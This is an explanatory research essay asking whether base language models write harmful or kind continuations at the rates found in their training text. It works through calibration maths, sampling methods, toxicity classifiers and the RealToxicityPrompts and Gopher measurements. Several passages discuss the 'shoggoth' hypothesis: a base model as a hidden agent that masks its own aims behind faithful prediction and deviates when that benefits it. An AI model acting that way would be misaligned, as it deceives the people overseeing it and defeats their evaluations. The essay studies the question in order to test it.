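# Whether base models' harmful and prosocial continuations track training-data frequencies

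## What a neutral predictor would write, and how a preference would show

A base model is a large language model trained only to predict text. Developers feed a neural network an enormous quantity of books, web pages, forum threads and computer code, and adjust it until it gives high probability to whatever comes next in each document. The chat assistants most people use have also gone through post-training, in which developers reward helpful answers and discourage harmful ones. Without post-training, a base model can still continue a story from its first half. Some of these continuations contain insults, threats or murders, and others contain apologies and rescues. If the model is only a predictor, the proportions should follow the text it learned from. If cruelty or kindness appears in its continuations consistently more often than in that text in the same contexts, something besides prediction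 is affecting the output, possibly a preference of the model's own.

People who expect no such preference usually think of the model as a simulator. The RLHF Book, an online textbook on post-training, traces the idea to "Simulators", a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer Janus, who held that a base model simulates its training distribution and that the characters in its output are products of the simulation, distinct from the model. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, describes a similar view, which it calls the operating system view. On this view, the model is a neutral simulation engine, and any aims in the text belong to the characters. On the opposing view, the model has its own aims and plays its characters to serve them. The usual symbol for this is the shoggoth, a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction that its makers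 bred as a servant and that later rebelled. Cartoons show it behind a friendly mask.

Marks and colleagues discuss this contrast mainly for post-trained assistants. They write that base models typically count as plain predictors, and they mention in a footnote the rarer claim that even a base model is already an agent that uses a predictor for its own ends and hides behind it. Experiments on base models bear only on that rarer claim. Both views distinguish the model from the characters it writes. *Inner Misalignment in “Simulator” LLMs* makes the same distinction, accepting the simulator picture but disputing what others infer from it about safety. A convincing murderer in a model's story is therefore evidence only that the model is good at writing murderers. To learn whether the model itself has a preference, one has to count how often murderers appear in its stories and compare that with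 how often a neutral predictor would write them.

### Prediction, loss and sampling

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens in a passage gives the probability of the whole passage, so the model assigns a probability to every possible paragraph even though it predicts one token at a time.

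Pretraining minimises log loss. If the model gave probability $q$ to the token that actually came next, the loss for that token is $-\ln q$, measured in nats. A token given 50% probability has a loss of 0.69 nats, and one given 1% has a loss of 4.6. Average log loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the actual frequencies. If a certain context continues with a threat 30% of the time, a model minimises its average loss by giving threats a probability of exactly 30%. A model that gives them zero probability has an infinite loss the first time a threat appears.

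Producing text also requires a method for picking tokens from the model's probabilities. Full sampling draws each token with exactly the probability the model gives it. Lowering the temperature shifts probability towards the more likely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only a fixed number of the most likely tokens. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced nucleus sampling, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, often 90%. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token.

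These methods can produce very different amounts of harm from the same model. Suppose that after the words "You are always" a model assigns 50% probability to "late", 42% to "welcome" and 8% to an insult. Full sampling produces the insult 8% of the time. Nucleus sampling at 90% never produces it, because "late" and "welcome" together already pass the 90% cutoff. Greedy decoding writes "late" on every run. If a more hostile context raises the insult's probability to 92%, nucleus sampling and greedy decoding both produce it every time. Truncation exaggerates whatever is already dominant, so it can make the model look kinder or crueler depending on the prompt.

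Researchers still truncate because full sampling tends to produce incoherent text. Holtzman and colleagues found this when they generated 5,000 passages from a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They blamed the unreliable tail of the distribution, where tens of thousands of improbable tokens together get too much probability. Searching for the most likely text gave endless repetition, and nucleus sampling, which cuts off the tail, came closest to human text on their measure of likelihood. The argument below about matching frequencies applies to full sampling, but much of the published evidence comes from nucleus sampling.

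### The toxicity score

Studies need a rule for which continuations count as harmful, and most borrow one from Perspective, a free classifier run by Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably make someone leave the conversation. The classifier gives each text a toxicity score from 0 to 1. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) set the common convention of treating a score of 0.5 or more as toxic.

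They also popularised a measure that is easy to misread. Their "toxicity probability" is the chance that at least one of 25 sampled continuations of a prompt crosses the toxicity threshold. If each continuation independently has a 3% chance of being toxic, the toxicity probability is $1 - 0.97^{25}$, or about 53%. A reader who took this for the share of continuations that are toxic would overstate that share almost eighteenfold.

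The classifier is also less reliable on generated text than on human text. When Gehman and colleagues checked it by hand, their judgments agreed with it on 88% of a sample of web documents (correlation 0.83) but on 80% of a sample of GPT-2's output (correlation 0.65). A measured difference in toxicity between generated and human text can therefore come partly from the classifier. It also overrates the toxicity of sentences that merely mention a minority identity.

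Gehman's team treated the score as a probability because Jigsaw had calibrated it. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) object in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that Jigsaw normalised the scores to a collection in which half the texts were toxic, which resembles no real corpus. Jigsaw also retrained the classifier without announcing every change. Hartmann's team cite a rescoring of Gehman's prompts with a later version, which moved about 10,000 from toxic to non-toxic and 232 the other way, a net fall of 49% in the number labelled toxic. Toxicity rates from different years are therefore not comparable unless someone rescored all the text together. That will no longer be possible after December 31, 2026, which Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives as the last day of service.

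Even a perfect toxicity score would cover only part of what "harmful" means, because a politely worded plan to poison a neighbour can score low. A low score also doesn't show that a text is prosocial, since neutral text such as a train timetable scores low too. Evidence about prosocial continuations has to come from other measures.

### Overall and conditional frequency

Suppose a corpus has 1,000 passages. In 900 of them somebody shares a recipe, and 1% of these go on to something cruel. In the other 100 two people quarrel, and 40% of these go on to something cruel. That makes 49 cruel passages (9 plus 40), so the overall frequency of cruelty is 4.9%. The conditional frequencies are 1% after recipes and 40% after quarrels.

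A neutral predictor that has learned this corpus perfectly will write cruelty 40% of the time when a researcher prompts it with quarrels, because cruelty follows quarrels that often in the corpus. This rate is eight times the overall frequency of cruelty, but it doesn't show a preference for cruelty. It is therefore a mistake to infer a preference by comparing output from provocative prompts with the average toxicity of the web.

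A matching overall frequency can also hide differences within particular contexts. A model might turn cruel after 30% of quarrels and after 19 in 900 recipes, just over 2%. Its overall frequency would again be 4.9%, the same as in the training data, even though it turns cruel less often than the data after quarrels and more often after recipes. A tilt here means a consistent difference between the model and its training data after the same contexts.

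### Why a well-trained predictor should match

The expectation that a neutral predictor will match its data rests on a short piece of calculus. Write $x$ for a context, $y$ for a continuation, $p$ for the distribution of the training text and $q$ for the model. Let $h(x,y)$ equal 1 if the continuation is harmful and 0 if it is not. Now reweight the model, making every harmful continuation more or less likely by a common factor:

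$$q_t(y \mid x) = \frac{q(y \mid x)\, e^{t\,h(x,y)}}{Z_t(x)}, \qquad Z_t(x) = \sum_y q(y \mid x)\, e^{t\,h(x,y)}$$

The number $t$ sets the strength of the change. At $t = 0$ the model stays as it was, a positive $t$ favours harm, a negative $t$ suppresses it, and $Z_t(x)$ keeps the probabilities summing to one. The expected log loss on the training distribution becomes

$$L(t) = L(0) - t\,\mathbb{E}_p[h] + \mathbb{E}_x[\ln Z_t(x)]$$

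The middle term is the benefit of raising $t$: each harmful continuation that really occurs in the data now costs $t$ nats less. The last term is the price, because probability moved towards harm has to come from everything else. At $t = 0$ the slope of $\ln Z_t(x)$ is simply the model's own probability of writing something harmful after $x$. Hence

$$L'(0) = \text{model's harm rate} - \text{data's harm rate}$$

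with both rates averaged over training contexts. If the model writes harm 5% of the time and the data contain it 3% of the time, the slope is 0.02, and a slightly negative $t$ lowers the loss. If the model writes too little harm, a positive $t$ does. When no such reweighting helps, the slope is zero and the rates are equal. The converse holds as well, because the loss curve bends upwards everywhere and a flat point is its minimum. Nothing in this depends on $h$ marking harm. Let it mark kindness, or mentions of cheese, and the same result follows.

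Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, prove a version of this for any numerical property of a text and give a lower bound on the gain. For a yes-or-no property, their formula implies that the gain from the best reweighting is at least twice the square of the gap between the rates. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use the same slope, but they rescale the probabilities of all strings to which a model gives more than a threshold probability. They show that the slope equals the mismatch between model and data on that set, and conclude that ordinary training should keep the mismatch small. Their result covers models with and without prompts.

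Using a single $t$ for all contexts guarantees only that the model's average rate of harm matches the data's. The model that predicts too little harm after quarrels and too much after recipes would still meet that condition. Reweighting harm only after quarrels reveals the error. The slope there is the model's rate of 0.30 minus the data's rate of 0.40, so raising $t$ lowers the loss. If training has made this correction too, the model's rate will match the data's after quarrels specifically. The match becomes more detailed when training can make such corrections within narrower groups of contexts.

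Whether pretraining gets that far is an empirical question. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) prove that when a model's possible answers are grouped by meaning, its confidence in the most likely group is calibrated if and only if no reweighting from a corresponding family would lower its loss. Likewise, the confidence is nearly calibrated when such reweightings could lower the loss only slightly, and vice versa. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (2023) established this approximate relation for simpler predictors. It remains unproved that pretraining rules out easy improvements of this kind.

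To test it, Nakkiran and colleagues ran over 650 experiments on models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They drew 50 answers per question at temperature 1, grouped them by meaning and checked whether, for example, answers that made up 70% of the samples were right 70% of the time. When base models answered directly, nearly every configuration was well calibrated, even with the smallest models. Post-trained models were often overconfident, which is one reason to look for a neutral predictor among base models. The questions covered trivia and mathematics, so the result makes it plausible, but does not show, that base models match their data on cruelty.

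The theory also requires that the model be able to predict, before it writes the first token, how its answers will divide among the classes. This condition failed when base models reasoned step by step before answering mathematics problems, and their confidence was too low. A story that turns cruel only in its fifth paragraph may be more like those problems than like a trivia question.

### How little a tilt costs

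The pressure towards matching is real, but for rare content it is faint. If some kind of continuation has frequency $p$ in the data and the model writes it with frequency $q$, the extra loss per occasion is

$$p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

| Frequency in the data | Frequency in the model | Extra loss per occasion, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 0.020 |
| 10% | 20% | 0.037 |
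| 1% | 2% | 0.003 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.002 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.0003 |

Predicting heads at 60% for a fair coin adds more than six times as much expected loss as predicting 2% for an event that happens 1% of the time. Braverman and colleagues list a perplexity of 23.7 for GPT-2, which corresponds to a loss of about 3.2 nats per token. A model that writes a rare cruelty 2% of the time instead of the correct 1% adds about a thousandth of that loss, and only where the cruelty was a plausible continuation.

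A tilt on rare content could survive training by accident. A real preference could also survive because it would raise the loss very little, so a low overall loss is poor evidence that a model has no leanings about rare things. Training is more likely to correct distortions that are large and uniform. Doubling the probability of every kind of cruelty in every context, for example, would be a simple pattern, and training includes enough examples to correct it even when each one carries a tiny penalty. Uneven distortions in rare contexts are much more likely to persist.

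### Where the prediction runs out

Every average in the derivation is taken over contexts from the training distribution. A context that never occurs there contributes nothing to the loss, so training doesn't directly push the model towards any particular rate after it. Experimenters often use such contexts, including half-sentences chosen for their toxicity, questionnaires, and invented dialogues between a person and an AI. The model continues these prompts by generalising from similar text, but there may be no training-data frequency to compare its output with. Kalai and colleagues list this kind of mismatch between training text and prompts among the ordinary causes of error in base models.

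Long outputs raise a separate difficulty because, after a few hundred tokens, the model is continuing mostly its own text, including its mistakes. The algebra above still applies to whole passages, but its premise becomes hard to satisfy because small errors in each token add up. If a model's loss exceeds the ideal by a thousandth of a nat per token, the excess reaches half a nat over 500 tokens. The bound that Braverman and colleagues give on the gap between model and data for a yes-or-no property is then 100 percentage points, which rules out nothing.

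This drift happens in practice. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, had base models of up to 72 billion parameters continue Wikipedia articles, stories and programs for as many as 1,024 tokens. The generated text became more random as it got longer, while the models' loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly. They attribute this to the model occasionally producing a token it has rarely seen, which then derails what follows. On prose, larger models drifted almost as much as small ones. At the rate their theory predicts for the stories, cutting the error tenfold would take ten billion times as much data. The last page of a long generated story is therefore weak evidence about what the model predicts after the first page, though nothing in these results suggests that drift favours harmful continuations over prosocial ones. Cao and colleagues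 also find that truncated sampling stabilises the text but raises log loss.

### What else could produce a tilt

Suppose a study finds that a base model writes cruelty in 6% of cases, while people wrote it in 3%. The easiest explanation to test is that the sampling method truncated the model's distribution by excluding unlikely tokens. Researchers can sample again from the full distribution or read the probabilities directly from the model. If the difference disappears, truncation caused it.

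Model error is harder to exclude. Marks and colleagues allow that even a neutral engine may have bugs. In *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) trained neural networks on artificial languages with known probabilities and found that the networks misjudge rare text. The simplest kind of error blurs the distinctions between contexts. For example, a model that misses the cues separating a joke from a threat will write too much cruelty after jokes and too little after threats. The gap between the model's rate of cruelty and the training data's should therefore change sign from context to context and narrow as models improve.

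Sometimes a model may seem to have a preference only because the researcher compared prompted output with an overall frequency, or used a corpus that the model never saw. Developers often filter toxic pages out of the training data (29 of the papers in the survey by Hartmann and colleagues use Perspective for that kind of work), and a model trained on filtered text will look less toxic than the raw web. Recent corpora also contain text about chatbots and text that chatbots wrote, including refusals and polite replies. A base model that reproduces such text is predicting its training data accurately. Outsiders can seldom check what a model was trained on. Of the four model families that Cao and colleagues tested, only one has public training details.

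Harmful events are more common in some kinds of fiction than in life. A loaded gun in the first paragraph of a thriller is far more likely to go off than one in a real drawer, and AI characters in novels cause harm more often than ordinary machines do. A model that continues such openings darkly may therefore match fiction exactly while differing widely from real life. The relevant comparison is with how human authors continued similar openings. Marks and colleagues raise a related possibility for assistants, that the model simulates a whole story and the plot leads a helpful character to behave in unwelcome ways.

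A preference would show up as a departure from training-data rates that blurring and truncation don't explain. In the simplest case, the model behaves like the training distribution reweighted by a fixed nonzero $t$, in the notation above, which multiplies the odds of harm by the same factor everywhere. If the factor is two, 1% becomes about 2%, 50% becomes 67% and 90% becomes 95%. These rates all move in the same direction, whereas blurring pulls high and low rates towards each other and truncation pushes them apart. An actual preference may not be this regular. Matching rates would count against the rarer shoggoth claim without refuting it, because an agent operating a predictor could predict faithfully whenever it had nothing to gain by doing otherwise.

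The most informative contexts are ones where the text offers no clue to the outcome and the correct rate is known in advance, such as a fair coin flip. Even if one side leads to something a model would supposedly welcome and the other to something it would avoid, a neutral predictor should give each side a probability of about half. Marks and colleagues report roughly this result for a base model, but not for its post-trained version.

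## RealToxicityPrompts: how often early models turned toxic

In 2020 Gehman and colleagues, at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, measured how often language models write toxic text when they continue sentences that people had posted online. They collected 100,000 real sentence openings, whereas an earlier study of social bias had used 60 artificial ones, and released the collection as RealToxicityPrompts.

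RealToxicityPrompts tested five systems. Three were successive OpenAI models, GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3, in versions with 117 million, 124 million and 175 billion parameters. The other two, CTRL and CTRL-WIKI, were the same 1.63-billion-parameter model from the software company Salesforce. Each of its training texts began with a control code, a label for the kind of source. CTRL was run with the code for web pages, and CTRL-WIKI with the code for Wikipedia.

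The prompts came from OpenWebText, an open imitation of GPT-2's training set that consists of pages linked from Reddit. The team scored its sentences for toxicity with Perspective, divided the score range into four equal bands and took 25,000 sentences from each. Half of the sentences were toxic by design, so their human-written endings are a distorted baseline for the models. The team used the first half of each sentence, about 12 tokens on average, as the prompt. When scored without their endings, 21,744 prompts were toxic and 77,272 were not.

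Each model generated 25 continuations per prompt, of up to 20 tokens each, using nucleus sampling (p = 0.9). GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for 88% of the toxic prompts and 48% of the non-toxic ones. The other models did so for 82% to 90% of toxic prompts and 44% to 60% of non-toxic ones. With no prompt, GPT-2 had a 33% chance of producing at least one toxic sample in 25.

### From 25 samples to one

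These figures are toxicity probabilities, so they depend heavily on the number of attempts. For unprompted text the conversion to a rate per sample is straightforward, because every sample starts from the same empty context and has the same chance $p$ of being toxic:

$$1 - (1-p)^{25} = 0.33 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.67^{1/25} \approx 0.016$$

About 1.6% of GPT-2's unprompted samples were toxic, or one in 63.

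Some prompts are riskier than others, so the same formula gives only a minimum for the average toxicity rate per sample. Once a prompt is almost certain to yield a toxic sample in 25 tries, extra risk barely raises its toxicity probability but still raises the average rate. A toxicity probability of 0.48 corresponds to a rate of 2.6% per sample if all prompts are equally risky. If 52% of prompts carried a 10% risk per sample and the rest carried none, the toxicity probability would still be 0.48, but the average rate would be 5.2%.

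| System | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Minimum average per sample | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Minimum average per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 0.90 | 8.8% | 0.60 | 3.6% |
| GPT-2 | 0.88 | 8.1% | 0.48 | 2.6% |
| GPT-3 | 0.87 | 7.8% | 0.50 | 2.7% |
| CTRL | 0.85 | 7.3% | 0.50 | 2.7% |
| CTRL-WIKI | 0.82 | 6.6% | 0.44 | 2.3% |

*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) lists direct counts for GPT-3 from HELM, a Stanford benchmark suite that has models continue 1,000 of the same prompts five times each. In HELM's original scoring, 3.4% of GPT-3's continuations were toxic after non-toxic prompts and 10.5% after toxic ones. Both figures are somewhat above the minimums in the table, as they should be. The check is rough because HELM turns off nucleus truncation by default, counts identical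 toxic continuations only once, and uses Perspective's score for part of a continuation instead of the whole.

### The rate in the training text

Gehman and colleagues also scored the toxicity of WebText, the collection of about 8 million documents that OpenAI used to train GPT-2, and found that 4.3% of the documents were toxic. In OpenWebText, which is about as large and shares at least 29% of its content with WebText, 2.1% were toxic. WebText had the higher rate even though OpenAI had used a list of offensive Reddit communities to exclude pages.

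The headline measure looks less alarming when applied to these corpora. A random sample of 25 documents would include at least one toxic document 67% of the time if drawn from WebText and 41% of the time if drawn from OpenWebText. GPT-2's unprompted figure was 33%, so by this measure the model appears less toxic than its training data.

The corpus figures are rates per document, while the model's figure is a rate per 20-token span, so that conclusion would be premature. A WebText document averages about 5,000 characters, and 20 tokens of English are about 80 characters. Suppose that each document contains 50 spans and that 4.3% of documents score as toxic. If a fifth of the spans in those documents are toxic and all other documents are clean, the rate per span is 0.9%. If each of the other documents instead contains one toxic span, the rate is 2.8%. GPT-2's 1.6% could therefore be almost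 twice the true rate in its data or just over half that rate.

Perspective's handling of long texts adds to the problem. Hartmann and colleagues report that it scored only the first 501 characters of each input, a limit that the published documentation omits. If that limit already applied in 2020 and the team submitted whole documents, the 4.3% figure mostly reflects how articles begin. *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023) compared the scores of ten whole documents with the average scores of their chunks, and concluded that a document's score does not accurately label the passages inside it.

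A better comparison would be between GPT-2's unprompted samples and the first 20 tokens of documents in WebText, its training data. The samples start from the marker that separates those documents, so a neutral predictor's samples should match the documents' openings, but RealToxicityPrompts does not report a toxicity rate for them. The comparison would also need samples drawn from the model's full distribution, because truncated sampling tends to remove insults after a neutral opening.

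### Harmless prompts with toxic endings

Harmless-looking prompts led to toxic text, and this result attracted the most attention. But "non-toxic" describes only the words in the prompt, and clean words can make a crude ending likely. Gehman and colleagues found 1,225 prompts after which each of the five systems wrote at least one continuation scoring 0.9 or higher. Many of these prompts were already toxic. The innocuous ones tended to contain an opening quotation mark or to stop partway through a familiar phrase. The models continued one of them, "So, I'm starting to think she's full", with "of it", "of water" and the obvious vulgar idiom.

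A neutral predictor should write that idiom often, because people do. The rate after non-toxic prompts measures how often toxic text follows a particular collection of half-sentences, and a figure of 2.6% or more is not surprising when the unprompted rate is 1.6%. The higher rates after toxic prompts are also unsurprising, since a text that begins with abuse is more likely than most to contain more of it. GPT-2 was more likely to swear when the prompt contained swearing, although the correlation was weak (0.17).

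### Books, Wikipedia and model size

If toxicity comes from the training data, models trained on different data should differ in toxicity. GPT-1 had the highest toxicity probabilities of the five models after both kinds of prompt, and without a prompt it took the fewest samples to reach a given level of toxicity. It was also the only one trained solely on books, from a collection called BookCorpus. Gehman and colleagues scored 100,000 random sentences from BookCorpus and found 9.1% of them toxic.

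Bandy and Vincent (2021), in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, reconstructed the contents of BookCorpus, a collection of free novels self-published on Smashwords. It nominally has 11,038 books, but only 7,185 are distinct. Romance makes up 26.1% of it, fantasy 13.6%, vampire stories 5.4% and horror 4.1%. Characters in such books swear at and threaten each other and describe sex, and Perspective gives all of this higher toxicity scores, whoever is speaking. The high-scoring unprompted samples that Gehman's team print from GPT-1 read like dialogue from these novels, including an insult about somebody's marriage and a profane declaration of desire.

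The explanation is plausible, but the numbers behind it are weaker evidence than they appear. The 9.1% for books is a share of sentences, while the 4.3% and 2.1% for web text are shares of documents, so they don't establish that the books were more toxic than the web pages. They also don't show whether GPT-1's toxicity rate matched that of its training data. That comparison would have been fair, because BookCorpus sentences average 13 words, close to the length of the generated samples, and GPT-1's unprompted samples began after a full stop, much as a new sentence in a novel does. But RealToxicityPrompts reports GPT-1's unprompted output as a curve of expected maximum toxicity, which doesn't give a rate per sample. Its prompted figures for GPT-1 use prompts taken from web sentences, a kind of text that was rare in the novels GPT-1 was trained on.

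*RealToxicityPrompts* describes CTRL-WIKI inconsistently. Its account of the experiment describes the model as CTRL with a Wikipedia control code, but it later calls it surprising that CTRL-WIKI was about as toxic as the others after prompts, given that it "was trained on just Wikipedia". The first description is correct. *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) describes a single model trained on 140 gigabytes of text that included Wikipedia, OpenWebText, posts from 45 Reddit communities, news and Amazon reviews. *BOLD* (2021), a study of bias in generated text, also uses the name CTRL-WIKI for CTRL with the Wikipedia code.

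The model's training data contained plenty of abuse. Without a prompt, the Wikipedia code alone still made its output much less toxic than that of the other systems, as one would expect of a predictor that has learned how encyclopedia articles differ from web pages. Most of the difference disappeared when half a sentence from the web followed the code. After non-toxic prompts, the toxicity probability was 0.44 under the Wikipedia code and 0.50 under the web code. In training, the Wikipedia code had come before Wikipedia text, so there is no clear training-data rate for that code followed by web text.

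Model size made little difference to how toxic the continuations of prompts were. GPT-3 has about 1,400 times as many parameters as the small GPT-2, but their results are almost the same. Gehman's team suggest this is because OpenAI designed GPT-3's training data to resemble GPT-2's. They also found that GPT-2 became more toxic when they retrained it on toxic text and less toxic when they retrained it on clean text.

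In the paper's appendix, a larger version of GPT-2, with 355 million parameters, behaved like the small one when given prompts, but its unprompted toxicity probability was 0.45 instead of 0.33, which converts to 2.4% per sample instead of 1.6%. RealToxicityPrompts describes the two models as similar. If each figure rests on 10,000 samples, as in the main unprompted experiment, a gap that large would rarely arise by chance. Both models learned from WebText, so their outputs cannot both match WebText's rate of toxic text. The cause might be an error in one model's predictions, or nucleus sampling, which can remove different amounts of toxic text from two slightly different distributions.

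### What the classifier got wrong

These rates all depend on Perspective, which agreed less well with human judges on GPT-2's text than on web documents. For each comparison, three members of Gehman's team judged only 100 texts by hand. Even a small error rate matters when toxic text is rare. If the classifier caught every toxic sample but also flagged 1% of the harmless ones, a true rate of 0.6% would appear as 1.6%.

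Some of the scoring errors were crude. In their rescoring, Pozzobon and colleagues list the prompts whose scores had changed most by 2023. "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" fell from 0.84 to 0.11, and a sentence about an Indonesian football club whose name includes an English sexual term fell from 0.87 to 0.01. Openings about Bitcoin and internet-connected devices had also counted as toxic, while the old version of the scorer had missed several compound swearwords.

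The original group of toxic prompts therefore contained many harmless ones. When Pozzobon's team rescored only the continuations, every model looked less toxic than in the published results. When they also rescored and regrouped the prompts, toxicity rose again, especially after toxic prompts, presumably because the harmless ones had left that group. The published 0.88 for GPT-2 is an average over both abusive prompts and harmless ones, including text about animals, that had been wrongly scored as toxic.

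Dialect is another source of error. Toxicity scores rose with the estimated probability that a text was in African American English, with a correlation of 0.16 for the prompts and 0.21 for their human endings. The correlation was 0.15 for unprompted text from GPT-1 and GPT-2, and 0.12 for unprompted text from CTRL. This bias probably inflates the scores of both human and generated text, so it distorts the absolute rates more than comparisons between the two.

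Identity terms can cause the classifier to flag harmless text as toxic, and these errors can spread from prompt to continuation. Hartmann and colleagues recall that in Jigsaw's early tests the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. GPT-2 tends to repeat identity terms from the prompt, slightly more so for minority terms than for majority ones, and each repetition can cause another false alarm. The classifier also systematically misses hate speech that relies on background knowledge instead of rude words.

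Length can change the score too. *Comprehensive Assessment of Toxicity in ChatGPT* (2023) reports that repeating the same replies 25 times raised their toxicity scores slightly. Longer replies did not score higher in general. For 20 insulting prompts, replies of about 74 words averaged 0.46 and replies of about 20 words averaged 0.48. The effect of repetition is small, but it is another reason not to compare 20-token samples with whole documents.

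### After Perspective

As of early December 2026, Perspective is in its last month of operation. Jigsaw stopped accepting new usage requests after February and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. No single classifier has replaced it. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the most used open alternative is Detoxify, which was trained on data that Jigsaw released for public competitions and so reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. According to its documentation, Detoxify marks profanity as toxic whatever the author's intent. OpenAI offers a free moderation service with thirteen categories of harm, but OpenAI can change the underlying model, as Jigsaw did with Perspective. Anyone can download Llama Guard and ShieldGemma and keep them unchanged, but these models take their definition of harm from a written policy in the prompt, so two studies that use the same model with different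 policies can measure different things.

Scores from these tools are not interchangeable. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) found that Perspective's scores had a correlation of 0.85 with Detoxify's and 0.72 with those from OpenAI's service in a set of tweets. Hartmann's team have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million snippets from 77 datasets. These can still serve as a reference for old text, but they don't cover anything a model writes from 2027 onwards.

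## Gopher: generated text compared with its own training text

Gehman and colleagues measured toxicity in 20-token samples from GPT-2 and in whole documents from its training data, which makes the two rates hard to compare. A year later DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a comparison of generated and training passages of similar length. It covered Gopher, a base model with 280 billion parameters, and five smaller models trained on the same text.

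Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Language Models*, call Gopher's training text MassiveText. Web pages that DeepMind collected make up 48% of it, books 27%, news 10%, computer code 3% and Wikipedia 2%. The remaining 10% comes from C4, a public collection of cleaned web pages. The team took random passages of up to 100 tokens from 200,000 documents in each source and mixed them in the same proportions as in training. Each model then wrote 25,000 samples of up to 100 tokens without a prompt, using nucleus sampling (p = 0.9). The team cut unfinished sentences from the passages and the samples and scored both with Perspective.

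The last two columns below give the unprompted toxicity probability, which the team list separately, and the rate per sample that it implies.

| Text | Mean score | Median score | 95th percentile | Share above 0.5 | Toxicity probability | Implied rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | 0.098 | 0.068 | 0.296 | 0.8% | – | – |
| 44 million parameters | 0.079 | 0.059 | 0.240 | 0.6% | 0.20 | 0.89% |
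| 117 million | 0.079 | 0.057 | 0.241 | 0.6% | 0.20 | 0.89% |
| 417 million | 0.079 | 0.057 | 0.241 | 0.6% | 0.20 | 0.89% |
| 1.4 billion | 0.078 | 0.057 | 0.240 | 0.5% | 0.19 | 0.84% |
| 7.1 billion | 0.072 | 0.055 | 0.192 | 0.4% | 0.13 | 0.56% |
| 280 billion (Gopher) | 0.075 | 0.055 | 0.223 | 0.4% | 0.15 | 0.65% |

Every model's text scored lower for toxicity than the training text. Gopher's mean score was 0.075, compared with 0.098 for the training text, and 0.4% of its text was classed as toxic, compared with 0.8%. Model size made little difference. Gopher has over 6,000 times as many parameters as the smallest model, but their mean scores differ by only 0.004. Rae and colleagues concluded that the models do not amplify the toxicity of their training data when they generate text without a prompt.

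Chance can't explain a gap this large. If Gopher's true rate were 0.8%, about 200 of its 25,000 samples would be toxic, give or take 30. The observed share of 0.4% is about 100 samples.

### Two rates for the same samples

The toxicity probabilities imply a smaller gap. If 0.4% of samples are toxic, about 10% of random sets of 25 should contain a toxic one, but the team reports 15% for Gopher, which implies that 0.65% of samples are toxic. The two rates differ in the same direction for all six models, by too much for rounding to explain. Both should describe the same 25,000 samples, so the team probably drew or scored the text differently for the two calculations.

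By the higher figures, Gopher's toxic share is about a fifth lower than its training text's, and the three smallest models' shares are slightly higher. A halving is therefore the largest estimated reduction. The means and medians don't depend on this conversion, and they fell for every model.

### Same size, different data

The choice of training data mattered more than size. DeepMind also trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on C4 alone. Its unprompted toxicity probability was 0.12, against 0.19 for the same-sized model trained on MassiveText, which convert to 0.5% and 0.8% of samples. The makers of C4 had removed every page that contained a word from a list of "bad words". DeepMind filtered its own web pages with Google's SafeSearch instead, because word lists also remove many inoffensive pages associated with minority groups. DeepMind ran the same test on OpenAI's 1.5-billion-parameter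 GPT-2 and got 0.42, or 2.2% of samples.

A neutral predictor should show roughly this order. In GPT-2's training data, 4.3% of documents are toxic. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021), an earlier DeepMind study, found 0.6% for C4, and Rae's team found 0.6% for MassiveText when they scored whole documents. But the share of toxic documents is again a poor guide to what a model will generate in 100 tokens. C4 and MassiveText are equally toxic by this measure, yet the C4 model produced fewer toxic samples. GPT-2's data is seven times as toxic as MassiveText, but its output is only about two and a half times as toxic as that of the MassiveText model of similar size.

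### Where the samples begin

Part of the gap between Gopher's output and its training text may come from how Rae's team built the baseline. They weighted the training passages by how much text each source supplies, but a model generating without a prompt should produce text resembling those sources in different proportions.

Rae's team followed Gehman's method, so their unprompted samples probably begin after the marker that opens each document. The web pages DeepMind collected average about 840 tokens, so web text contains many of these markers. Books average 120,000 tokens, and DeepMind divided them into pieces of about 7,000 tokens, each with its own marker. By these figures, books supply 27% of the training text but only about 4% of the markers.

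A neutral predictor starting from a marker should then write book passages about 4% of the time, whereas 27% of the baseline came from books. This difference affects toxicity because books and computer code had the highest toxicity scores of all the sources. Suppose that 2% of book passages and 0.36% of other passages are toxic. The baseline would then be 0.8% toxic and the predictor's samples 0.42% toxic, which is almost exactly Gopher's share. Similarly, if book passages had a mean score of 0.17 and other passages 0.07, the smaller share of books would lower the overall mean from 0.098 to 0.075. These numbers are invented to show the size of the effect, but they aren't extreme, since Gehman and colleagues found that 9.1% of the sentences in a collection of self-published novels were toxic.

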